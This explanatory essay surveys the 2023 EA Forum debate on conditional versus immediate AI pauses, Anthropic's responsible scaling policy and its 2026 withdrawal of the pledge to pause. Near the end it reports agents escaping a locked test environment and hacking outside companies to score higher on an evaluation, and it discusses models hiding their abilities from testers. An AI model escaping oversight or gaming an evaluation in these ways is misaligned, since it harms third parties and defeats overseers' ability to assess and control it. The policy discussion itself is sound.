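# Conditional versus immediate AI pauses in the 2023 EA Forum pause debate

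## What did the debaters mean by a pause?

The AI Pause Debate was a series of essays published in September 2023 on whether to halt, temporarily or permanently, the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of them had come to believe that advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, which they call an existential risk. Nearly everyone who wrote for the series took that risk seriously, but they disagreed about whether a pause would reduce it, partly because they used "pause" to mean quite different policies.

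### From an open letter to a debate

The word "pause" had come into public use six months earlier. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, "for at least 6 months". During that time, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. If the companies did not quickly agree to stop, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. In the debate that followed, "moratorium" usually meant a stricter measure, a ban with no fixed end date that would probably be set by treaty and that authorities could lift for systems they judged safe.

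A week later, the institute gave a measure for "more powerful than GPT-4" in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation used to train a model as a good proxy for the model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation. A legal limit of this kind is called a compute threshold. It targets frontier models, which are general AI models at least as powerful as the strongest now available. Products already on the market and ordinary AI research would have continued.

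More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. Axios reported in *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) that the people most worried about AI disagreed over the letter with each other as well as with AI enthusiasts. The institute conceded that the regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, but it hoped a pause would help build the political will for them.

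Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced the EA Forum series on 8 September 2023. West thought the letter was unlikely to stop anyone, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way of reducing existential risk, and much about that strategy was still unclear. According to the introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week*, the format was loosely based on that of *Cato Unbound*, an online journal in which invited critics reply to a lead essay. Eleven people agreed to take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and two of them stayed anonymous.

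Three essays opened the series on 16 September, and the rest followed at roughly one a day. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists them all. David Manheim, of the research organisation ALTER, described what a moratorium might contain. Nora Belrose, of the AI research group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would backfire, and Thomas Larsen, of the Center for AI Policy, proposed specific policies. Zach Stein-Perlman then wrote about how to think about slowing AI. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Manheim on 18 September. Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, considered the possibility of a pause that never ends. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, argued for taking the issue to the public, and Quintin Pope warned about AI concentrating power. On 22 September Manheim published a second essay, and Remmelt, another contributor,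 wrote about other communities that want to stop the large AI companies. On 25 September an employee of a major AI laboratory published the last main essay, "Aim for conditional pauses", under the name AnonResearcherMajorAILab. Two of the eleven, Buck Shlegeris and an anonymous professor, have no essay on the list.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the closing summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), in October. He thought there was little real debate, since most participants "posted their manifesto and went home" and the real exchanges took place in the comments, especially under Belrose's essay.

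### The anonymous researcher's five options

Most of the essayists argued for or against one policy. The anonymous researcher first laid out a range of policies and asked how good each would be if it succeeded, regardless of feasibility.

The loosest policy is "full steam ahead", in which companies race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work), test for safety only where testing does not slow them, and publish their models so that outsiders can help. The researcher thought this would drastically raise existential risk. Under iterative deployment, developers treat AI like other new technologies. They release a system, watch for harm, fix what goes wrong, and keep a way to withdraw the system if the harm is serious. The researcher thought this was better because people could catch some dangers while they were still small.

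The essay defends a conditional pause, in which regulators set a level of risk in advance. Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it is inclined to do, and they must stop improving capabilities when a model reaches the set level. They can resume only after producing enough evidence that the risk will not arise. The researcher's example came from ARC Evals, a group that tested whether models could copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help. A company might have to pause once its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. The threshold should allow for error by including a safety margin, which is the gap between the ability that triggers the pause and the ability that would be catastrophic. A company can also bind itself to something similar without any law by adopting a responsible scaling policy,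 a commitment to adopt safeguards or to stop when its models reach stated abilities.

The researcher rated this well above iterative deployment and could imagine it removing a significant part of the total risk, depending on the details. Two objections carried some weight. One was that less careful developers would use the time to catch up. The other was overhang, meaning hardware or algorithmic progress that builds up unused during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in ability when it ends. The extreme case is a fast takeoff, a rise in ability so abrupt that it leaves little time to notice faults and correct them. (Overhang was itself a slippery word. One commenter under West's announcement asked people to say what they meant by it, since it most often stood for something narrower, namely how far companies could quickly scale up their largest training run.)

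The fourth option is the "unconditional temporary pause", a ban on models above a compute threshold, regardless of test results. "Unconditional" is the researcher's word; Manheim spoke of a moratorium and Elmore of an indefinite pause. "Immediate pause" is a plainer name for a halt that begins as soon as governments can enact it. The researcher assumed that the resources needed to destroy the world shrink by half an order of magnitude each year, about a factor of three, so the legal threshold would have to fall at the same rate. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of 100,000, and a limit that once applied to a handful of companies would cover a great many computers. The ban therefore ends either when governments replace it with another regime or when the threshold falls so low that somebody breaks the law and builds AGI. The researcher called this option clearly worse than a conditional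 pause and was unsure whether it was even better than iterative deployment.

The strictest option, an "unconditional permanent pause", would forbid all progress towards AGI, including new training algorithms, better chip designs and the study of how existing models behave. The researcher tentatively ranked it first, either in that form or with one tightly monitored government project working on safe AGI. A world able to coordinate that well could probably handle its other large problems too, so it would have less need of AGI soon, and it could get many of the same benefits in other ways. The researcher rejected only the version that allows research to continue and relies on extreme surveillance to enforce the pause. The rest of the essay leaves out permanent pauses because almost nobody thought one was achievable.

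The researcher specifically disliked a ban that starts early and is too weak to last, but did not object to stopping AI as such. This ranking is therefore not ordered by strictness.

### Alexander's five categories

Alexander also sorted the positions into five categories, along different lines. In a simple pause, as in the open letter, companies stop for six months or some other fixed period. A surgical pause aims to start just before dangerous AI arrives and to last as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. Alexander reckoned that the ideal length would be 1.9999 years if China were two years behind. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency to vet frontier models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Supporters of a total stop assume that regulators could not test such systems safely, or that the systems would fool them. The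 fifth category is no pause.

Alexander classed the anonymous researcher's position as a surgical pause, Manheim's and Larsen's as a regulatory pause, Bensinger's and (more loosely) Elmore's as a total stop, and Belrose's as no pause. Some of these labels fit badly. A surgical pause ends when rivals are about to catch up, but the researcher's conditional pause ends when a developer has shown that the risk is under control, which could happen years earlier or later. In an email that Alexander printed as a footnote, Elmore objected that the division between a "mere pause" and a regulatory one came from the opponents of pausing, and that most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one in which regulation could take shape.

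Many of the participants had signed the letter, but according to Alexander, the organisers could find nobody to argue for the simple pause it literally requested. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the halt might not delay them, and when it ended the world would be back where it started or slightly worse off. Manheim called a voluntary six-month halt a distraction, though one that had widened the range of policies people were willing to discuss. Bensinger came closest to defending it. He thought a temporary, voluntary halt was more or less "obviously a good idea", but far too small to make survival much more likely.

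### How a pause starts, what it covers and how it ends

Both lists of five mix three questions that a proposal has to answer separately: what starts the pause, what it covers and what ends it. "Unconditional temporary pause" specifies the start but is vague about the end, while "regulatory pause" specifies the end with little detail on how the pause would begin. Four of the debaters answered each question as follows.

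| Debater | What starts it | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim | A date: countries legislate now and the ban takes effect in 2025 | Training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body has not reviewed | Approval of the system in question; looser rules as experts come to agree that a type of system is safe |
| Elmore | Enactment, as soon as possible | Training, anywhere in the world, that takes significantly more resources than current models | Success in alignment research, or effective regulation; if neither comes, nothing |
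| Bensinger | Enactment, as soon as possible, with voluntary halts welcome meanwhile | Progress towards AI smarter than humans, large training runs first | Technical readiness for such AI, after a pause of several decades |
| Anonymous researcher | A test result above a set level of risk | Further capability improvement once a system crosses that level | Sufficient evidence from the developer that the risk will not arise |

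(Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.)

Nobody in the last column gives a date for the pause to end. Even Elmore, who said on The Inside View podcast (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*) that "pause" meant an indefinite global halt, had in mind things that could end it. The Future of Life Institute has since taken the same approach. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which appears beside the original letter, gives no number of months and demands a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it.

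So all four pauses are conditional in how they end, and the label "conditional pause" describes a difference in how they start. Some of the conditions are harder to meet than others. A developer might satisfy the anonymous researcher's within a year, while Bensinger's would take a generation. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe at all, and if he is right, a pause that requires proof would tend to continue by default. But a disagreement about how much evidence of safety to demand is much narrower than one about whether to stop AI.

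In the comments, Manheim and the anonymous researcher ended up arguing about where to set the trigger for a pause. Manheim suggested that they differed most on "a strategic detail", which was whether the world needs a blanket ban on very large models until an international system can identify the dangerous ones. The researcher agreed that they had little disagreement overall, but thought this detail was important because a ban tied to demonstrated danger should win far more support. Manheim replied that no one could yet write a clear criterion for too much danger, and asked how a size limit differed from the researcher's own conditional ban. The researcher considered "more powerful than GPT-4" to be a criterion already, but a poor one.

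On 22 September, Manheim wrote that the biggest surprise of the week had been "how misleading the terms being used were", and that many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters had in mind. One such disagreement had appeared in the comments on Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), where a commenter described the proposed pause as a stop-gap and said the essay was attacking a straw man. Belrose replied that a stop-gap is temporary by definition, and that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that a global pause will follow.

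That reply has some force, and it shows that Manheim's diagnosis doesn't explain every disagreement. In a note added to the essay, Belrose made two separate objections, that a global pause that achieves its supporters' aims is unlikely ever to happen, and that it would do more harm than good if it did, because enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Someone who holds both views will oppose both a temporary pause and a lasting one, however carefully the other side defines them. In other cases the confusion was real and has lasted. Alexander later wrote a satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter proposes a mutual, enforceable agreement between the United States and China, and the opponent replies every time that America cannot pause alone.

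## Should a pause wait until tests show danger?

A conditional pause works only if the test detects danger early enough. The anonymous researcher's example, self-replication, is a sensible thing to watch for, because developers can withdraw a faulty model only while they still control every copy. Besides the trigger of 80% of subtasks with 80% reliability, the researcher suggested stopping once a model passed 10 of the 12 tasks ARC Evals was then using. Regulators would judge each model after training by what it could do, whereas under a compute threshold they would judge it beforehand by its size.

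### The case for waiting

The researcher claimed that a conditional pause has five advantages over an immediate one, two of them political. One is that almost anyone can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so people only have to agree on which systems count. Opposition should shrink as the condition becomes less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. The other is that a conditional rule is easier to enact, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

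Waiting also gives safety researchers stronger models to study, though other participants disputed how much this helps. It gives everyone practice in living with AI, which makes misuse easier to observe. The researcher was least sure of the last advantage, that a later pause might give alignment researchers more years of work in total because clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will to pause and so make the pause longer.

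The researcher conceded that an immediate pause has four advantages. It is easier to explain, which matters a lot in a public campaign, where a message gets perhaps five words. It is easier to implement correctly, though governments routinely enforce far more complicated rules. It carries less risk of missing the moment when models become an existential danger, though a cautious trigger such as the 10 tasks could make that risk tiny. It also gives companies less to manipulate.

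The researcher did not expect the leading companies to game a conditional rule in the near term, and cited OpenAI's Superalignment commitment as a sign that they cared about safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to control AI much smarter than people. That evidence is weaker now, because OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. This makes a company's promises a poor guide to how it will behave under a rule, even though abandoning a research programme is different from cheating on a test.

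### Gloor's doubts

In the comments, Lukas Gloor agreed that it made sense to pause at the latest point that was still likely to be safe, but saw no reason to assume that point was still ahead. Gloor expected a fast takeoff, reasoning that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more, so a modest increase in scale might also greatly expand what AI can do. Gloor gave a 70% chance that going from AI that could do a fifth of human cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take between 3 and 300 times more training computation.

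The researcher replied that the speed of takeoff hardly matters if the trigger comes first. Unless companies ignore the rule, a conditional pause fails only if a model escapes its developer's control during training or testing, before deployment, or hides its abilities from the testers. The researcher thought both would be extremely difficult, probably too difficult for a human in the model's position. The researcher called the chance of a model managing either before some model passed 10 of the 12 tasks "negligible", and thought regulators could even set the bar somewhat higher.

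Gloor did not think it especially likely that a model would leap past every test at once, and worried more that evaluators would lack political power or become too friendly with the companies. Gloor suggested paying auditors according to how much ability they could draw out of a model, with at least three auditors per model. Gloor also described a third kind of failure, in which the test works but the warning comes too late. In Gloor's example, a model fails a test, and the authorities ban all training runs that use more than a fifth of the computation used to train it. Other developers keep finding better algorithms, and hobbyists keep improving public models, until somebody reaches the same ability within the limit. A larger safety margin would help, but Gloor asked whether people were sure that tests with a proper margin should not have triggered already.

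In response, the researcher proposed testing the strongest models throughout the pause, tightening the limit when necessary, and withdrawing models that people had improved too far. That rules out publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since nobody can recall them once they are public. The researcher also pointed out that better algorithms would undermine an immediate pause in the same way. Gloor replied that an immediate pause has the bigger margin, "as big as we can muster". Gloor would still have been happy enough with a really well-designed conditional pause, so by the end they mostly disagreed about how large the margin should be.

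### How long does a margin last?

To put numbers on Gloor's example, suppose the limit is one *M*th of the failing model's computation, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every *T* months. A developer working at the limit then matches the failing model's ability after *T* × log₂ *M* months. With a limit of one fifth and a halving time of nine months, that is 9 × 2.32, or about 21 months.

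Faster progress shortens this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The figure is illustrative, but it is close to the anonymous researcher's assumption of half an order of magnitude a year. Anthropic also treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress, caused by AI doing the research, as a threshold for much stronger safeguards. In its example, algorithms would then become nine times as efficient each year.

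| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Limit at 1/5 of the failing model | Limit at 1/25 of the failing model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (halving every nine months) | 21 months | 42 months |
| 3-fold | 18 months | 35 months |
| 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 9-fold (double the 3-fold rate) | 9 months | 18 months |

These times are rough estimates. They leave out improvements to models that are already public, which need no large training run, and they assume that research on algorithms continues at full speed even though companies can no longer test ideas at the largest scale. Catching up with the model that failed the tests would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because the trigger should be set some way below the dangerous level.

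Still, a bigger margin is unlikely to solve the problem, because the last column shows that making the limit five times stricter only doubles the time the margin lasts. Regulators could preserve the margin by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the limit would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years, and it would start to cover many more computers. The researcher had made the same complaint about immediate pauses. It applies to any pause that limits computation but lets research on algorithms continue, whether the pause starts immediately or after tests show danger.

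### A company promises to pause

On 19 September 2023, in the middle of the debate, Anthropic committed to a conditional pause. Its responsible scaling policy, written with advice from ARC Evals, sorted models into AI safety levels, each with stricter security and deployment rules than the one below. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the rules for the level they were about to reach.

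A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of self-replication. To meet the self-replication threshold, it had to pass half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. This threshold is much more sensitive than one that requires 80% of subtasks with 80% reliability. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning threshold and the level it was worried about, so that a model could not cross the buffer between two tests.

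Anthropic's promise to pause did not depend on what competitors did. According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

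In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. Companies would commit first, and governments would then make the rules binding, which is easier when most of an industry already complies and only a few firms do not. Hubinger thought careful testers could already establish what a model was able to do, though not what it would try to do, so capability tests would be enough at first. A model that might be able to seize power would need much deeper evidence, from research into its inner workings, and scaling would stop until that research succeeded.

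Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, supported the same policies but wanted something stricter. If everyone shared Karnofsky's view of the risks, the world would pause at once, stop building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and stop looking for better algorithms. But Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, feared that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause, perhaps limited to some countries or to large training runs. Karnofsky guessed that a US law against training runs larger than current ones would probably be good, but that an executive order likely to be overturned by the next administration would be bad.

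Karnofsky argued that scaling policies could appeal to people who thought the danger was remote, and that agreeing to some conditions for a pause does not mean denying that others exist. He also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He disclosed at the start of the essay that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

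### How Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic changed the self-replication trigger first, turning it into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stricter safeguards. The company had decided that self-replication at that level did not require level 3 protections after all. On its own, this is a weak reason for the change, because a trigger with a safety margin is supposed to take effect before the danger arrives. But the 2023 policy had allowed Anthropic to replace tests that proved too cautious, and the new version required a positive argument that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds.

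Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer at the same time. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Gloor and the researcher had argued a year earlier about how big such a buffer should be.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.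 It also said that governments had done little and that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. The revised policy of April 2026 adds that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. Once it has a highly capable model, it will delay if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In a close race against careless rivals, the situation that most worried the debaters, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

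Karnofsky has since said in an interview, quoted in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, that a promise to pause regardless of what others did was "never the intent" of these policies. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic published in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

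The policy achieved some of what its supporters hoped for. Anthropic developed better filters against weapons-related requests and put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such frameworks. But the commitment to pause failed. Hubinger had argued that companies would accept strict conditions because these applied only to future models, and the anonymous researcher had also seen an advantage in nobody having to give anything up. This also means that nobody learns whether a company will keep its commitment until keeping it requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic changed its mind before it reached the most demanding levels. Another commenter had written under Hubinger's post in early 2025 that voluntary policies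 were unlikely to make any company stop alone, and that the post's title might be roughly right about policies that governments enforce. Hubinger replied that government had been the second step of the plan all along.

### Have models passed the 2023 triggers?

Models have probably met Anthropic's standard. Its example tasks in 2023 included adding a feature to a piece of software and exploiting a basic security flaw, and a model needed to succeed only once in ten attempts. Language models were then essentially chat interfaces, as Anthropic recalled in February 2026, but by that date they could write and run code, use computers and carry out many steps on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed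 in widely used software for nearly two decades. These are not results on the 2023 tasks, and they don't show whether models meet the anonymous researcher's stricter standard of 80% reliability on self-replication.

Events in 2026 tested the researcher's prediction about escape harder. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also mentions escapes that summer by models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies.

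The researcher had in mind a model copying itself beyond its developer's reach, which goes further than breaking out of a test environment. The researcher also predicted that the warning would come before the escape, and that may have been right, since models could probably do most of the 2023 tasks before July 2026. But the warning had no consequences, because no regulator had adopted the trigger and Anthropic had withdrawn its own version.

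Companies have nonetheless stopped for shorter periods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July breach forced the company to pause its training. This pause was a response to danger, but an accident triggered it, not a threshold set in advance as the researcher had wanted.

Anthropic followed on 30 November by delaying its newest model for six weeks while it strengthened safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions. It also limited its own staff's use of the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he would like the law to block the training and deployment of new models until developers have built matching safeguards, and CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to limits on computing power. In the terms of the 2023 debate, this is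 a conditional pause. A federal centre would decide when to start it, once new legislation had given the centre that power.

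## Why did others want to stop without waiting for tests?

Manheim, Bensinger and Elmore all wanted governments to act before any test had found a dangerous model. But Manheim saw no use in the short pause that Bensinger would have welcomed, and Elmore was campaigning for an indefinite global pause.

### A ban until reviewers exist

Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, could not support any of the concrete pause proposals made at the time. Nobody had clear criteria, the countries and companies that mattered had not agreed to take part, and nobody could monitor an immediate halt, let alone enforce one. A company or country that stopped alone would mostly help its least responsible rivals. But Manheim also thought AI was an emergency, and that people should at least put safeguards in place even if they could not yet agree whether the danger had arrived.

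Manheim proposed that governments make developers register any model larger than GPT-3, along with its training data, safeguards and expected abilities. Governments would also enforce existing laws when people used AI to break them. Every country would immediately pass a ban on unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4, which would take effect in 2025. An international body would review these systems and could reject them. Manheim conceded that the ban would do little about the most obvious immediate harms. This was part of its purpose, because lawmakers might otherwise spend all their time on those harms and never address the larger ones.

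One commenter objected that Manheim's examples of present harm, such as software that can design chemical weapons, came from specialised systems that a limit on large language models would not cover. Manheim replied that governments need to track computing power in both cases. His reply is a fair defence of the register but does not support the ban. No country passed such a law, and no international review body existed at the start of 2025.

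### Where Manheim and the anonymous researcher differed

The anonymous researcher first took Manheim to be saying that the world should pause at once because much of the risk lay in the near future, and was not sure that it did. Manheim answered that engineers and treaty negotiators mean different things by "near future". Climate treaties take a decade or more to convene. Nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to start and another three or four to produce a treaty. Governments therefore had to begin now, whether the danger was close or some way off. Manheim suspected that models would set off the remaining alarms within two years, in which case the researcher's conditional pause might begin before Manheim's ban did.

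The researcher agreed about beginning now and wanted to push for a conditional pause straight away, which made the blanket ban more puzzling. In the short term, Manheim was most worried about misuse, which is far easier to test for than whether a model has harmful aims of its own. A ban could perhaps be limited to models that pose a great risk of misuse. But Manheim thought any general system powerful enough for serious misuse would also be powerful enough to risk a full takeoff. The researcher doubted that the two dangers would arrive together.

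They still differed on a "strategic detail", namely what to do with a very large model that nobody can yet judge. Manheim would forbid it, while the researcher would let a company build and test it, and make the company stop if the model failed. Manheim doubted that anyone could write a clear criterion for too much risk, partly because the question involves value judgements and partly because nobody knows how new abilities arise. A size limit is easy to apply, though it may be a poor criterion, as the researcher complained, and Manheim meant it to last only until something better replaced it.

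The researcher wanted regulators to judge a model after training, but Manheim's ban covered training itself, so the review had to happen before it. An early review means that nobody creates the dangerous model, which matters if someone could steal it or it could escape during testing. But if nobody knows how abilities arise, which is Manheim's best argument for the ban, reviewers can't know what a planned model will be able to do either. They would have to rely on its size, the behaviour of smaller models and the developer's forecast. A cautious body might approve almost nothing on that evidence, which could make the ban hard to lift.

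### What is a two-year pause worth?

Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted an international agreement, as Manheim did, but also thought weaker measures were worth having. Bensinger argued that humanity was so unprepared for AI smarter than people that almost any proposal that really stopped progress would be better than the status quo, and that even unenforced promises had some value. If Google DeepMind announced in enough detail that it had stopped, Bensinger could fairly easily be 75% confident that it had, though not 95%.

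Bensinger also didn't much mind if the careful companies stopped and the careless ones continued, because he thought the future would look no better if the careful ones built AGI first. The anonymous researcher strongly disagreed with that premise and thought many of Bensinger's conclusions depended on it.

In the comments, Manheim wrote that a pause of six months or two years made sense only if doom was closer than that, because companies would keep building infrastructure and preparing data, and progress would jump when the pause ended. Bensinger replied that if doom were three years away, there would be far too little time to learn how to control such systems, so a jump after the pause would only slightly worsen a plan that was already hopeless. Even if a two-year pause delayed doom by only six months, governments would have six more months to step in, and a first pause might make people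 more willing to consider a longer one.

Manheim answered with a hypothetical case in which people have a 50% chance of keeping AI under control if they get three years, but only a 10% chance if they get a two-year pause followed by 18 months of rapid progress. The pause would give them Bensinger's extra six months but lower their chance of success by 40 percentage points.

Bensinger's argument can be put into the same calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the pause leads governments to create a lasting regime they would not otherwise have created, and suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is 90% with such a regime and 10% without it. The chance of success with the pause is 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which is above 50% only if *q* is above one half, and that is a lot to expect from a six-month pause.

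Manheim granted that the extra months might seem worth it to a pessimist who put the chance of doom at 99.95% without the pause and 99.99% with it. On those figures, the pause is worthwhile if *q* is greater than about 1 in 2,250. The value of a short pause therefore depends mostly on how likely doom would be without a lasting regime, and Manheim did not see how anyone could be 99.95% sure of doom.

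Manheim also had a reason to think *q* was small. When AI improves more slowly, it produces less of the alarming evidence that governments would need before taking stronger action, and governments without a plan ready usually take years to react. But Manheim also called the 50% gamble unacceptable, and preferred an indefinite system of international control to either option.

### Elmore's case against waiting for the right moment

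Some people told Elmore that the best pause would come right at the edge of superintelligence, when researchers could study the models most like it, so campaigning should start later. Elmore did not see how anyone could know where that edge was. A pause there would also be precarious, because the first developer to break it might produce a superintelligence. Nor can anyone schedule a pause precisely, because the time needed to win support for one and put it into effect is unknown.

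These are good arguments for a wide safety margin, but they do not by themselves favour an immediate pause, because a conditional pause can have a wide margin too. Campaigners can also start early on a rule that takes effect later, as both Manheim and the researcher wanted to.

Elmore also claimed that pausing gets harder with time, because people come to rely on AI and enjoy using it, and the companies become more involved in writing their own rules. The chokepoints that make enforcement possible, such as Nvidia's near-monopoly on the necessary chips, may also disappear. The researcher instead expected the will to pause to grow as the evidence of danger became clearer.

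### Should campaigners go to the public?

Elmore thought people worried about AI had relied too much on working inside companies and governments and had neglected outside pressure. Her model was the animal welfare movement, in which one charity could praise the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a "clean meat" company while another attacked Tyson on social media. She also thought "Pause AI" was a message anyone could understand, and that it put the burden on companies to prove their products safe.

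The public already seemed to support a pause. In the week after the open letter, 58% to 61% of American adults told the pollster YouGov that they supported one, depending on the wording, although a repeat of the poll by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%. In August 2023, another poll found 58% in favour of a six-month pause. In a separate YouGov poll that month, 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted AI to develop slowly and deliberately. These figures show that the idea did not put people off, but they are weaker evidence that voters would accept a global moratorium with no end date, since the pause in the August question lasted only six months and supporting a pause in a poll requires no sacrifice.

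The anonymous researcher agreed that public pressure could get more done, which they called a huge advantage, but still opposed campaigning for it. One objection was that the public would demand an immediate pause, because a conditional one is too subtle for a slogan. Elmore thought "Pause AI" was hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, but the researcher said this drastically underestimated people's ability to misinterpret things.

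The researcher's deciding objection was that public pressure would push companies to do safety work that looked good and, in the extreme case, to replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations departments. The researcher believed that the best alignment research happened inside those companies and would suffer most because it was hard to explain to outsiders. Governments might also choose policies that looked good over policies that worked, as some had done by banning plastic straws. Few issues reach a large part of the public without becoming controversial, so a campaign might cause deadlock over measures that politicians would otherwise have passed quietly.

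Elmore had a version of the last fear, that Donald Trump would call for a pause and everyone who disliked him would turn against it. But Elmore thought AI would become a partisan issue with or without campaigners. Two bills from 2026, both on the EA Forum's page of posts about an *AI moratorium*, are slightly relevant. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, and in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. All three sponsors are on the left of American politics. Both bills are blunt in the way the researcher expected, but that does not show that public campaigning produced them.

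### One pause or several?

After the debate, the best-known argument for waiting came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the effects of advanced AI. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours why he had not signed the 2023 letter. He argued that a pause would do the most good once AI had begun to automate AI research, because having two years instead of two months at that point could decide whether developers make the technology safe. He also expected political will to be greatest then. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the chance of a later one, and the companies that joined it would lose ground to those that cared least about the risks. Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

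A commenter on the EA Forum summarized this as the claim that society may get only one chance at a pause. Elmore called that "asinine". She argued that people would become more supportive of pausing as they grew more familiar with the idea, that nobody could reliably time a demand for a pause, and that "to get a pause at any time you have to start asking now".

Elmore also said Shulman had since clarified that the objection was to unilateral pauses. In another thread, Shulman explained that if the United States slowed down without a solid agreement, its lead would shrink, leaving it less able to stop when stopping mattered most. Shulman therefore thought campaigners should ask for an agreement between states. Another commenter replied that a pause by the leader might also slow its rivals, who copy its models, or might persuade them to stop too. Shulman thought the lead would still shrink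 on balance. By then Shulman and Elmore both favoured an international pause, but Elmore thought an American pause would make the world safer even if no other country joined.

Two forum participants also discussed whether an early pause would use up the will for a later one. One asked why there should be only one pause. A first pause could create the institutions and precedent for a second, and if it lasted long enough for researchers to build better-aligned AI, later pauses would be easier and more useful. The other, who thought of the willingness to pause as limited, accepted that this was possible, but argued that people would be less willing to try again if they saw nothing useful come out of the first pause, and that almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4.

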